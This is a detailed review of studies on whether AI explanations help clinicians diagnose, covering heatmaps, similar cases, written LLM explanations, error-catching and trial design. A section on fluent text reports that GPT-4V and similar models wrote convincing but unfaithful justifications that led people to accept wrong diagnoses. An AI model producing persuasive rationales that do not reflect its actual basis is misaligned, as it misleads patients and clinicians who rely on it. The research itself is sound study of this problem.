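Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested whether clinicians do better when an AI system gives them more information. They asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images, ten in each of five conditions. In the first condition, the clinicians had no help. In the second, they saw the model's diagnosis (healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour). The third added the probability of each diagnosis, the fourth added the tumour's estimated location, and the fifth showed the location at both high and low confidence. The model was 81% accurate.

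*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that accuracy was lower with detailed explanations than with the diagnosis alone, and that clinicians found the detailed versions harder to understand. The researchers concluded that more explanation does not always improve trust or diagnosis.

All the clinicians went through the conditions in the same order, so they may have been tired when they reached the most detailed explanations. The probabilities may also have caused some of the harm. They are closer to a fuller prediction than to an explanation, because they don't show what the model relied on. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian and Asan, 2025), another analysis of 28 breast-care professionals, found that high confidence scores increased trust but also led to overreliance and lower accuracy. Low scores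 made the participants slower and less inclined to agree with the model.

### Specialists and non-specialists

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), an earlier chest X-ray experiment, suggested that explanations mainly help doctors who don't specialise in reading images. Arrows on the image raised the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine doctors by 5.7 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. The 3.4-point rise in radiologists' accuracy was not significant. With the arrows, the non-specialists did about as well as the radiologists.

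The difference between the two groups is uncertain because the researchers did not test whether 5.7 is significantly larger than 3.4, and the analysis covered only six X-rays. On the one X-ray that many doctors got wrong, the arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably too. The benefit may depend on how hard the image is for the person reading it, which would also fit the ophthalmologists' results on mild disease.

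All the advice in that experiment was correct, so anything that made doctors follow it would have raised their accuracy. In a 2024 American study, 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. About half of the doctors saw boxes around the abnormal area, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own. When the advice was right, doctors who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical X-rays. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, too close to show a difference between the groups.

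All the advice in the 2024 experiment came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than a prediction alone. Radiologists prepared the boxes and examples by hand, and a real model's explanations might be worse. When the advice was right, non-specialists did better with boxes than with examples of typical X-rays only if the system reported high confidence, while radiologists did better with boxes only if it reported low confidence.

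Newer studies don't support a simple rule that less expert readers gain more from explanations. Among the dermatologists, experience was unrelated to the gain. The clinicians dating pregnancies were all new to judging by eye, so explanations should have helped them more, but their average gain was small and uncertain. The imaging review describes a study of 16 readers in which seeing similar cases helped specialists most. A box around a fracture could plausibly still help an emergency doctor who would otherwise overlook it, but the evidence comes mostly from experiments in which experts drew the explanations.

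### Heatmaps, similar cases and named features

Researchers have studied heatmaps most, and the better studies are the least encouraging. Besides the neurosurgeons' result, the imaging review reports that colour-coded maps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists who already had the model's predictions. Like heatmaps, boxes and arrows show only a location, but they are easier to read and may work better for small abnormalities that a doctor could miss.

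**Named features** give the doctor a reason to consider as well as a place to look. The dermatologists' system, for example, lists visual signs that dermatologists already use to recognise melanoma. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, this kind of explanation did not produce a significant gain. The system in that experiment displayed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones, while the newer version displays only the most certain. The researchers suggest that the longer list confused people, which would fit the breast-imaging result. But the newer model was also more accurate, and the dermatologists who used it had fewer other questions to answer.

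A named feature may not be what led to the model's diagnosis, either. In the newer dermatology system, separate output layers predict the diagnosis and the features. Both use the same earlier layers, but the diagnosis isn't calculated from the named features. Such an explanation could improve a dermatologist's diagnosis by pointing out a real sign of melanoma, even if the model's diagnosis was based on something else.

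Three small studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison of types of explanation. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmaps and similar explanations poorly, often because they highlighted the wrong place. A companion study, also with ten radiologists, found no improvement in detecting tumours. In the third, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on named features. They reported better understanding and trust, and scored the scans more accurately. According to the imaging review, this is evidence that the type of explanation matters, but the studies also differed in other ways, and the third had only seven readers.

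Explanations that show similar cases get the most enthusiastic support in that review. In the study of 16 readers, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another study, ten readers did better when they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. The reviewers think such explanations work because doctors have to compare alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted area.

The results from pregnancy scans and chest X-rays are less favourable. When the AI's advice was right, explaining it with typical X-rays worked less well than using boxes, and showing matching parts of fetal images produced no clear gain. One sonographer complained that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". A "similar case" can mean quite different things. A whole image from a past patient with a confirmed diagnosis can give a doctor new evidence about the disease, but a patch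 from an old scan may only show what the model treats as similar, and the doctor may not see the resemblance.

None of these studies compared heatmaps, similar cases and named features using the same images, the same predictions and comparable doctors, so the differences between the types could come from the task, the model or the readers. Named features and well-chosen past cases seem more worth testing further than heatmaps, but the evidence is too thin to rank them, and Haag's meta-analysis found no significant difference between types.

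### Could these studies have detected a small effect?

These studies mostly could not reliably detect a small effect of explanations on diagnosis. Jin and colleagues based their sample size on a pilot with six trainees, in which the *prediction* had a very large effect. They calculated that they needed only 13 participants. They recruited 35, but the calculation did not show that this was enough to detect the much smaller effect of a heatmap. Djoumessi and colleagues did not calculate a sample size, and three of their six readers were also co-authors.

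We can estimate the precision of the pregnancy study's result from each clinician's reported change in error. With explanations, error fell by an average of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of about 4.5 days to an increase of about 1.7. A study of ten clinicians who vary this much has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about four days, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The non-significant result is therefore compatible with explanations being useful or slightly harmful.

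The dermatology study was larger and did find a significant gain, of 2.8 percentage points on a test of 16 images. Each image counted for 6.25 points, so dermatologists averaged less than half an additional correct answer each. They all read the images first without explanations, then read the same images in the same order with them. The researchers left at least two weeks between sessions and didn't reveal that the images were repeats, but nobody read the images a second time without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from seeing the images again. The 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye-tracker gained 2.3 points, which was not significant by itself.

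Randomly assigning dermatologists to separate groups would avoid this problem. But if scores varied as much as in this study, a trial would need about 260 dermatologists per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.8-point gain.

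## Do explanations help people notice when the model is wrong?

Explanations have rarely helped people catch a model's mistakes, and written explanations can make people more likely to accept those mistakes. This matters because safety is one of the main reasons for explaining medical models. For example, if a model diagnoses pneumonia and its heatmap highlights a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray, a doctor can see that something is wrong and ignore the diagnosis.

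An explanation can help a doctor catch a wrong prediction only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong, and the doctor notices the difference and acts on it. Often the difference is small. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, for example, heatmaps concentrated on the chest about as much for false alarms as for correct findings. A doctor also usually sees only one patient's heatmap, while developers checking whether a model relies on shortcuts can compare thousands.

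Researchers can test whether explanations help people notice a model's errors only by showing them wrong predictions, and some studies include none. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so the improvement in its title doesn't show whether explanations help people catch wrong advice.

### Two earlier experiments

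Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Some cases came with a model's recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it matched the consensus of experts in psychiatric drugs. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easy-to-understand explanation, clinicians chose significantly less accurately than they did without help.

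*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested heatmaps with deliberately biased models. Clinicians from 13 US states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

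According to Patient Safety Learning's 2023 summary, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with normal predictions and explanations than with no help, but 11.3 points less accurate with biased predictions alone. Accuracy was about 2.3 points higher when heatmaps accompanied the biased predictions, but this difference was not statistically significant.

### Ten doctors in Pavia

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the covid-19 study in which clinicians favoured SHAP, also measured how often they agreed with the model. Ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each judged ten predictions of whether a patient needed to be in hospital. The researchers chose the cases so that exactly five of the ten predictions each doctor saw were wrong. The doctors knew that some were wrong, but not which ones. On average, they agreed with 86% of the predictions.

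The imaging review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes the 86% as compliance "even on deliberately misclassified cases", but the figure covers all the cases. The doctors agreed with the model in 86 of 100 judgements. Only 50 of the predictions were correct, so the doctors must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

That is a high rate, but the study can't show that explanations caused it. No doctor judged the cases without explanations or recorded a decision before seeing the prediction, so some may have reached the same conclusion on their own. The doctors also saw the five correct predictions first, which may have built trust. "Wrong" meant only that the prediction differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, and interviews with two of the doctors suggested that many of these cases were borderline.

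Taking longer didn't seem to help doctors notice wrong predictions. One of the two doctors spent more time on the patient's details when the prediction was wrong, but still agreed with 90% of the predictions overall. More experienced doctors tended to agree with the model more often, while the three who were familiar with AI agreed less often, with 70% to 80% of its predictions. With only ten doctors, either pattern could be due to chance.

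### Skin images: the public and doctors

A much larger experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested both the public and doctors. An earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives the detailed figures.

The researchers asked 623 members of the public to judge whether skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The simplest showed only the model's prediction and confidence. The others added a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. Each person judged 12 images with and without the display. The model was right about ten and wrong about two.

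The displays changed the public's accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Display | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the model was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with the prediction alone was statistically significant. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published paper from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, rounds these two effects to 13% and 21%.

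People still scored highest overall with written explanations because the model was usually right, though the overall differences between displays were not significant. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. At those rates, they would raise average accuracy with any model that is right more than about 58% of the time.

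But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Someone who dismisses a melanoma is in much more danger than someone who worries about a harmless mole, and most of the improvement in this experiment came from recognising harmless moles.

When the model was wrong, written explanations also made the public worse at judging whether their own answers were right. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that people were more confident in their wrong answers with help from the language model.

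The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference was not significant. When the model was wrong, none of the displays changed the doctors' accuracy much.

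Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a "firewall" against the model's errors, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks because doctors who are right only 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but their score stays the same. The public started at 69.7%, so bad advice could lower their scores much more.

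Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of the students than of the doctors were "deferential", meaning they gave correct answers only on images that the model also got right. This measure has a similar problem. Each participant saw two or three wrong predictions on average, and someone with an 11.5% chance of getting each of those images right would miss all of them about 70% to 80% of the time, even without looking at the model's predictions. So the measure partly reflects a lack of skill, which may also help explain why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

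The written explanations seemed to improve doctors' sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without help. The benefit remained when the model was wrong, while other explanations weakened the correlation. This could matter in practice because a doctor who feels unsure about a wrong diagnosis is more likely to order a test or ask a colleague.

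### Step-by-step reasoning or a list of diagnoses

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a better result for written explanations. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group had no help. The other three each saw a different kind of output from the language model GPT-4: a brief answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

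| What radiologists saw | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(Where there is a range, the figure depended on whether the model's explanation was correct.)

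Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was significantly larger than the gain from either other format. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. But the last column supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a brief answer.

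Some of the benefit probably came from better advice, since the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after the researchers statistically adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases that all three versions got right or all three got wrong, though they note that this removes cases where the model's help made a larger difference.

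The radiologists also don't seem to have relied much on checking the model's reasoning. When the model's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if it wasn't. If they had been looking for flaws in the reasoning, we would expect incorrect reasoning to make them more doubtful.

The figures for wrong diagnoses come from very few patients. The model misdiagnosed four when it gave step-by-step reasoning, five when it gave the brief answer and seven when it gave the list (counting only the first entry). Radiologists were also counted as "following" the model whenever they gave the same diagnosis, which some would have done without help.

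Even so, the result for the list is a warning, because a list seems like a natural way to help doctors, who are trained to consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth.

### When the explanation and the prediction don't match

A wrong prediction can come with an explanation that is mostly true. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested such mismatches with 85 doctors and medical students, who each judged 80 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was correct.

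Explanations helped when right suggestions had good explanations and wrong suggestions had poor ones. In those cases, participants were 6.3 percentage points more accurate with both a heatmap and text than with the suggestion alone. Text by itself brought no such benefit.

When the quality didn't match, people generally did better with no explanation. Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and heatmaps combined with text lowered it by 3.9, though the second drop was not quite significant. Across all the X-rays, these gains and losses cancelled out, and no kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy.

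When the model was wrong, text explanations misled participants the most. Accuracy on those X-rays was 6.2 points lower with text alone than with heatmaps alone, and 7.3 points lower than with the two together. When the text was mostly correct but the model's suggestion was wrong, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the suggestion than with no explanation. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, and an explanation that the radiologists had rated highly misled participants into agreeing.

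An explanation can warn a doctor only if the model tends to explain its wrong predictions badly. Kayser and colleagues' model did tend to do this, but they deliberately chose cases with a wide range of explanation quality. Mismatches between the quality of the explanation and the correctness of the diagnosis may therefore have been more common than they would be in a hospital. Improving the text could make explanations less useful as warnings, since a model that writes better might describe the X-ray accurately even when its diagnosis is wrong.

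### Why fluent text can persuade without being faithful

In the skin experiment, one model made the prediction and GPT-4V wrote the explanation afterwards, so the explanation couldn't directly report how the first model reached its prediction. In the X-ray experiment, a single system predicted the finding and then wrote text to go with it. Both methods produce an argument for the prediction, and they can do so even when the prediction is wrong. Readers may mistake this argument for a report of how the model reached its prediction.

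A model's explanation can support a wrong diagnosis without containing invented facts. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely described signs that weren't there, but often cited signs that were unclear or only partly present. In one case, it mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. Its explanation cited a mismatch between the two halves of the mole, which is a recognised warning sign of melanoma but can also occur in harmless unusual moles. A dermatologist might know this, but a lay reader probably wouldn't.

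Text also takes less work to interpret. People have to work out what a heatmap's highlighted area means or compare similar images themselves, but a written explanation gives them the interpretation. Xu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "irregular border" can also change how people see the image, so that an unclear edge starts to look irregular. They acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

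Choosing the type of explanation they prefer doesn't protect people from this. Participants in the X-ray experiment ranked text highest on average and heatmaps lowest. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate.

Step-by-step reasoning is different because the model writes the steps before its answer, so the steps can affect the answer. They still may not describe what the model relied on. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that language models' explanations can be unfaithful and may then be of little help in checking the model's reasoning. One way to test faithfulness would be to change a step and see whether the answer changes, just as researchers delete an input to test a SHAP plot.

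GPT-4 and GPT-4V date from 2023, and current language models are much more capable. Doctors using current models would have fewer errors to catch, but the remaining errors could come with more convincing arguments. We can't tell from these experiments whether doctors would miss more or fewer errors overall.

### Designs meant to make people check

Some researchers have tried to design explanations that make people think before they agree with the model. In the imaging review, the two safety tests with positive results used such designs, and Cabitza and colleagues ran both tests.

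In one study, ten readers saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which the researchers call a "judicial" approach because it resembles hearing both sides of a case. This helped readers match their trust to the model's reliability. In the other, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of an explanation of the model's answer, and the review reports no sign that they became complacent. Accuracy improved in both studies, but they were small and came from the same research group.

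Adding more detail to an ordinary explanation hasn't had the same effect. In an experiment described in the review, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details made them less likely to rely on wrong suggestions. In a study of six readers, scores for named features and typical examples raised the readers' confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

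Another approach is to ask doctors for their own diagnosis before they see the model's. Xu and colleagues recommend this over showing the model's answer first, after comparing the two. When doctors saw the model's answer first, the share classed as deferential rose most with written explanations, by 19 percentage points. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy, and the measure of deference partly reflects skill. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis more when doctors saw them before forming an opinion. An early suggestion may help a doctor think of a diagnosis they would have missed, but it may also make a wrong diagnosis harder to abandon.

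Other proposals still need testing. Xu and colleagues suggest showing doctors conflicting evidence when their first diagnosis differs from the model's, and asking for a second human opinion when the model's advice substantially changes a diagnosis. Xu also told Columbia DBMI that health AI for the public should sometimes clearly warn people not to rely on its answer. Such a warning would help only if the system could detect which answers were likely to be wrong.

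Checking also takes time. In the X-ray experiment, participants took 36.0 seconds per image with the suggestion alone and 43.1 seconds with both a heatmap and text. In Pavia, the two doctors interviewed spent an average of over 30 seconds on a decision-tree explanation and 17 seconds on SHAP. The researchers suggest the extra effort might encourage critical thinking. But the doctors saw every kind of explanation before they said whether they agreed with the prediction, so the study can't show whether the decision tree helped them catch more errors.

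## Have explained models been tested in patient care?

Some hospitals use explained models on real patients, but there seems to be no randomised trial in patient care that compares a prediction with and without its explanation. Searches of open-access medical papers, preprints and the web in early December 2026 found none. They did not cover trial registries systematically, so they may have missed a trial that is under way or unpublished. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, which searched five databases up to November 2025, also found no randomised controlled trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review from September 2026, still lists this comparison as one that future studies should make.

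### From stored cases to real patients

Reader studies of stored cases cost little to run, but the doctors usually have no other patients waiting, and their mistakes harm nobody.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. Researchers learn whether the measurements arrive in time, whether the predictions are still accurate and how many alerts staff would get each day. They can also save the explanations and check them for faults, such as a drug code that the hospital doesn't use. A silent trial can't show how the explanations affect clinicians.

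In live use, clinicians see the output while they are treating patients. *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, for example, describes a sepsis model that researchers analysed with SHAP and then connected to a hospital's record system, where it ran every hour and triggered alerts. Researchers can use live settings to check whether clinicians open an explanation and whether it arrives before they decide, but without a comparison group they can't tell what the clinicians would have done anyway. The insulin system that He and colleagues tested on stored records has given doses and explanations at Zhongshan Hospital since December 2022, but years of use are not evidence that the explanations help.

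A randomised trial supplies the comparison by leaving it to chance which patients, clinicians or wards get the explanation.

Trials in real care matter because better judgements don't always change decisions. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, asked 51 oncologists how long three invented patients with lung cancer would live, before and after showing them a prediction from an imaginary algorithm. The share of accurate estimates rose by 20.9 percentage points, from 54.9%. Some of this gain came from the study's design, because many of the predictions were ranges centred on the answer that counted as correct. Yet the oncologists recommended palliative care and advance care planning about as often as before. Parikh and colleagues suggest that algorithms "prioritizing explainability" may influence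 decisions more, but did not test any explanations.

### The nearest evidence

The imaging review sorted its 51 studies by how close they came to clinical use. In 21, experts or clinicians only looked at the explanations or gave their opinions. Four reached the top level, "prospective clinical deployment", but two of these provide less evidence about explanations in patient care than that label suggests.

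*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in two San Diego emergency departments during the first wave of the pandemic. Doctors received a second copy of each chest X-ray with a coloured map of possible pneumonia. Over a month, 45 doctors answered three survey questions about a total of 202 X-rays.

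The imaging review reports that these doctors saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses. The original paper doesn't support either statement. For 41 of the 202 X-rays (20%), doctors said that the map had contributed to their decisions. They could name more than one kind of decision:

| Decision the map contributed to | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Tests | 11 |
| Length of stay in the department | 11 |
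| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Whether to admit the patient | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

Several doctors said they had ordered covid-19 tests because of the map, and some of those tests were positive.

The study by Carlile and colleagues doesn't establish that the map improved care, because it had no comparison group and did not check whether the doctors' decisions were right. Doctors could also decline the survey, so those with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The map took an average of four minutes to appear, and a busy doctor might already have read the X-ray by then.

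The map displayed the model's estimate of the probability of pneumonia at each point of the X-ray, so it was the prediction itself, not a Grad-CAM explanation of it. Carlile and colleagues write that they could have shown a single number instead. Showing the number to some doctors and the map to others would have tested whether seeing the location helped.

In the other study, *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a model that checks whether an ultrasound image used to measure a fetus's growth shows the right slice of the head, abdomen or thigh bone. The model outlines the anatomy, scores features such as symmetry and magnification, and calculates its result from those scores. The explanation is therefore part of the calculation, as in the retina model.

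Bashir and colleagues recorded new scans at two hospitals but ran the model only on the recordings. To find out whether the explanations were useful, they showed 12 still images to 46 clinicians from six hospitals. The clinicians called the explanations useful in 75.0% of their responses and the outlines useful in 72.4%. Trainees found the explanations useful least often, in 66.7% of responses, compared with 80.1% for the most expert group. The researchers acknowledge that they did not assess whether the model improved clinicians' scans or patients' outcomes.

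The imaging review also describes a system that grades narrowed neck arteries and significantly improved diagnosis at three centres. The review doesn't separate the effect of the system's explanations from the effect of its predictions.

A registered Danish trial, Rigshospitalet's *Human-AI Collaborative Intelligence for Improving Fetal Flow Management*, randomly assigns 92 clinicians to a control group or to feedback from an explainable model that interprets ultrasound measurements of blood flow. It may add evidence, but if the feedback helps, this trial, too, won't show whether the clinicians needed the explanation.

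### Trials of whole systems

Randomised trials have shown that some AI systems change patient care. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a model flagged patients whose ECGs suggested a high risk of death. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the control group. This secondary result is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 44% to a 99% reduction in risk. Patients in the alert group also received more intensive care, but the researchers write that they don't yet fully understand how the alerts reduced deaths. An alert could save lives just by getting a doctor to the bedside sooner, with or without an explanation.

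The Swedish mammography trial is much larger, with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it found 73.8%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial compared screening with and without the system, so we cannot credit any of the benefit to an explanation.

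Pooling such trials doesn't solve this problem. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) combined five randomised trials, all comparing AI with standard care. It found an average improvement of 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.362). Without the trial with the largest effect, the result was no longer statistically significant.

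Even this modest estimate is doubtful because the paper's figures don't fit together. The four trials of deep learning had an average effect of 0.381, and the fifth trial, with 58 doctors, had an effect of 0.022. The overall average could be 0.182 only if the fifth trial had more than half of the total weight, although it was by far the smallest. The paper also divides its five trials into three specialties, but the counts add up to six.

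### How many patients would a trial need?

One obstacle to testing explanations in patient care is the number of patients required. Suppose clinicians who see a model's prediction are right for 85% of patients, and adding an explanation raises this to 86%. That is close to the gain of 0.8 points that neurosurgeons made with heatmaps. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

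n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.85 and p₂ is 0.86, so n is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1204) / 0.0001, or about 19,400. The trial would need about 39,000 patients in total. The number falls quickly if the explanation has a larger effect:

| Accuracy with prediction | Accuracy with prediction and explanation | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 86% | 39,000 |
| 85% | 87% | 9,400 |
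| 85% | 90% | 1,400 |
| 85% | 95% | 280 |

Parikh and colleagues planned their experiment to detect a gain of 10 points, so about 50 oncologists were enough. Adding an explanation to a prediction is unlikely to produce a gain that large.

These figures are for a trial that randomizes each patient separately. A trial that randomizes clinicians instead needs more patients, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. Suppose each clinician sees 100 patients and differences between clinicians account for 2% of the variation in whether a decision is right. The trial then needs 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3, times as many patients, for a total of roughly 116,000.

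A trial that measured patients' health could be even larger. If 5% of patients have a serious complication, and one in ten of the extra correct diagnoses prevents a complication, a one-point gain in accuracy would lower the complication rate only from 5% to 4.9%. Detecting that would take about 1.5 million patients. Researchers can't realistically run such a trial for every SHAP plot, so they will usually have to measure decisions and infer the effect on health from other evidence.

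Testing whether explanations help clinicians catch the model's errors may take fewer patients, and it would measure what matters most for safety. If clinicians are right on 50% of the cases the model gets wrong, and a good explanation would raise this to 60%, a trial would need about 770 wrong predictions in total. That means about 7,700 patients if the model is wrong for one patient in ten.

### Randomising the display

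A hospital that already uses a model could run the comparison inside its own software. Every clinician would see the prediction, and the software would randomize, for each patient, whether the explanation was shown too. The trial would need just as many patients, but each would cost much less to include because the system already makes the predictions and records what clinicians do. A group of hospitals whose system assessed 1,000 new people a week would reach 39,000 patients in about nine months.

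Vanderbilt University Medical Center has promoted pragmatic trials, which take place in ordinary care, for testing whole AI tools. In VUMC News' *AI predicts blood clot risk in hospitalized children* (2023), Daniel Byrne, director of AI research at its AI laboratory, calls a pragmatic trial that randomises individual patients "the most ethical and effective way" to find out whether such tools are safe and effective. The same method would work for testing an explanation, which is easier to switch on and off than a whole tool.

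Such a trial would need some safeguards:

- Each patient keeps the same display throughout their stay, so that staff don't see an explanation on Monday and lose it on Tuesday.
- The analysis includes all patients in their assigned groups, even if nobody looked at the explanation.
- Researchers confirm the diagnosis in the same way in both groups. If an explanation prompts doctors to order more tests, as the map in San Diego did, those tests could uncover more disease and distort the comparison.
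- The results for right and wrong predictions appear separately.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase trust but may also make clinicians trust wrong recommendations too much. To protect patients during the trial, an independent committee could check the results partway through and stop the trial if clinicians were accepting more wrong recommendations when they saw explanations.

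Carryover is harder to prevent, because doctors will remember what they learned about the model from one patient's explanation when they treat the next patient without one. The trial would then underestimate the effect of explanations. Assigning whole wards to one display or the other avoids most of this but needs many more patients. As a compromise, each ward could switch between the two displays every few months. Researchers could then compare each ward with itself, although staff would still remember some of what they learned.

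Showing the explanation only when doctors click a button would make its effect harder to detect. If doctors opened it for only 30% of patients and it improved accuracy by one percentage point for those patients, the average gain would be 0.3 points. The trial would then need about 440,000 patients instead of 39,000. Such low use is a real concern because most of the neurosurgeons Jin and colleagues surveyed wanted to see a heatmap for fewer than 30% of scans.

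Researchers could enrol fewer patients by asking doctors for a first diagnosis and randomising whether they see an explanation only when they disagree with the model. When the doctor and the model already agree, an explanation is less likely to change the decision. Suppose they disagree about one patient in five, doctors end up right in half of those cases without an explanation, and the whole one-point gain in overall accuracy comes from those cases. Explanations would then raise accuracy in the disagreements from 50% to 55%, which a trial could detect with about 3,100 disagreements, or 15,600 patients. Doctors would have to record a diagnosis before seeing the prediction, which takes time and may change how they use the model. This design would also miss cases in which an explanation could have warned a doctor that the diagnosis they and the model agreed on was wrong.

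## What do reporting standards and regulators ask for?

Few reporting standards or regulations stop researchers from calling a medical model explainable without testing its explanations. TRIPOD+AI, the main guideline for papers on prediction models, has no item on explaining a model's predictions. European and American regulators want manufacturers to tell users how well a system works and where it may fail, but they don't require any particular kind of explanation, such as a SHAP plot or a heatmap.

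### What TRIPOD+AI requires

TRIPOD+AI applies to any paper that develops or tests a medical prediction model. Its 27 main items cover what authors should report about their patients, methods and results. The T stands for "transparent", which refers to the paper, not the model. Authors can report a black-box model transparently if they describe how they built and tested it.

Some papers nevertheless cite TRIPOD+AI as a reason to add explanations. Zhang and colleagues, whose ten-step guide teaches the usual SHAP paper, write that items 12e and 14 "require transparent explanation and fairness evaluation". They also list item 25 as a reason to interpret a model with SHAP. The checklist that Collins and colleagues published doesn't support this:

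| Item | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| 12e | The measures and plots they used to evaluate the model's performance, and why they chose them |
| 14 | Any steps they took to make the model fair, and why |
| 25 | Their overall interpretation of the study's main results |

Item 12e gives discrimination, calibration and clinical utility as examples of what to measure. Item 14 is about fairness, as Zhang and colleagues say, but authors need only describe what they did to meet it. The "interpretation" in item 25 refers to how authors interpret their findings, not to whether anyone can interpret the model.

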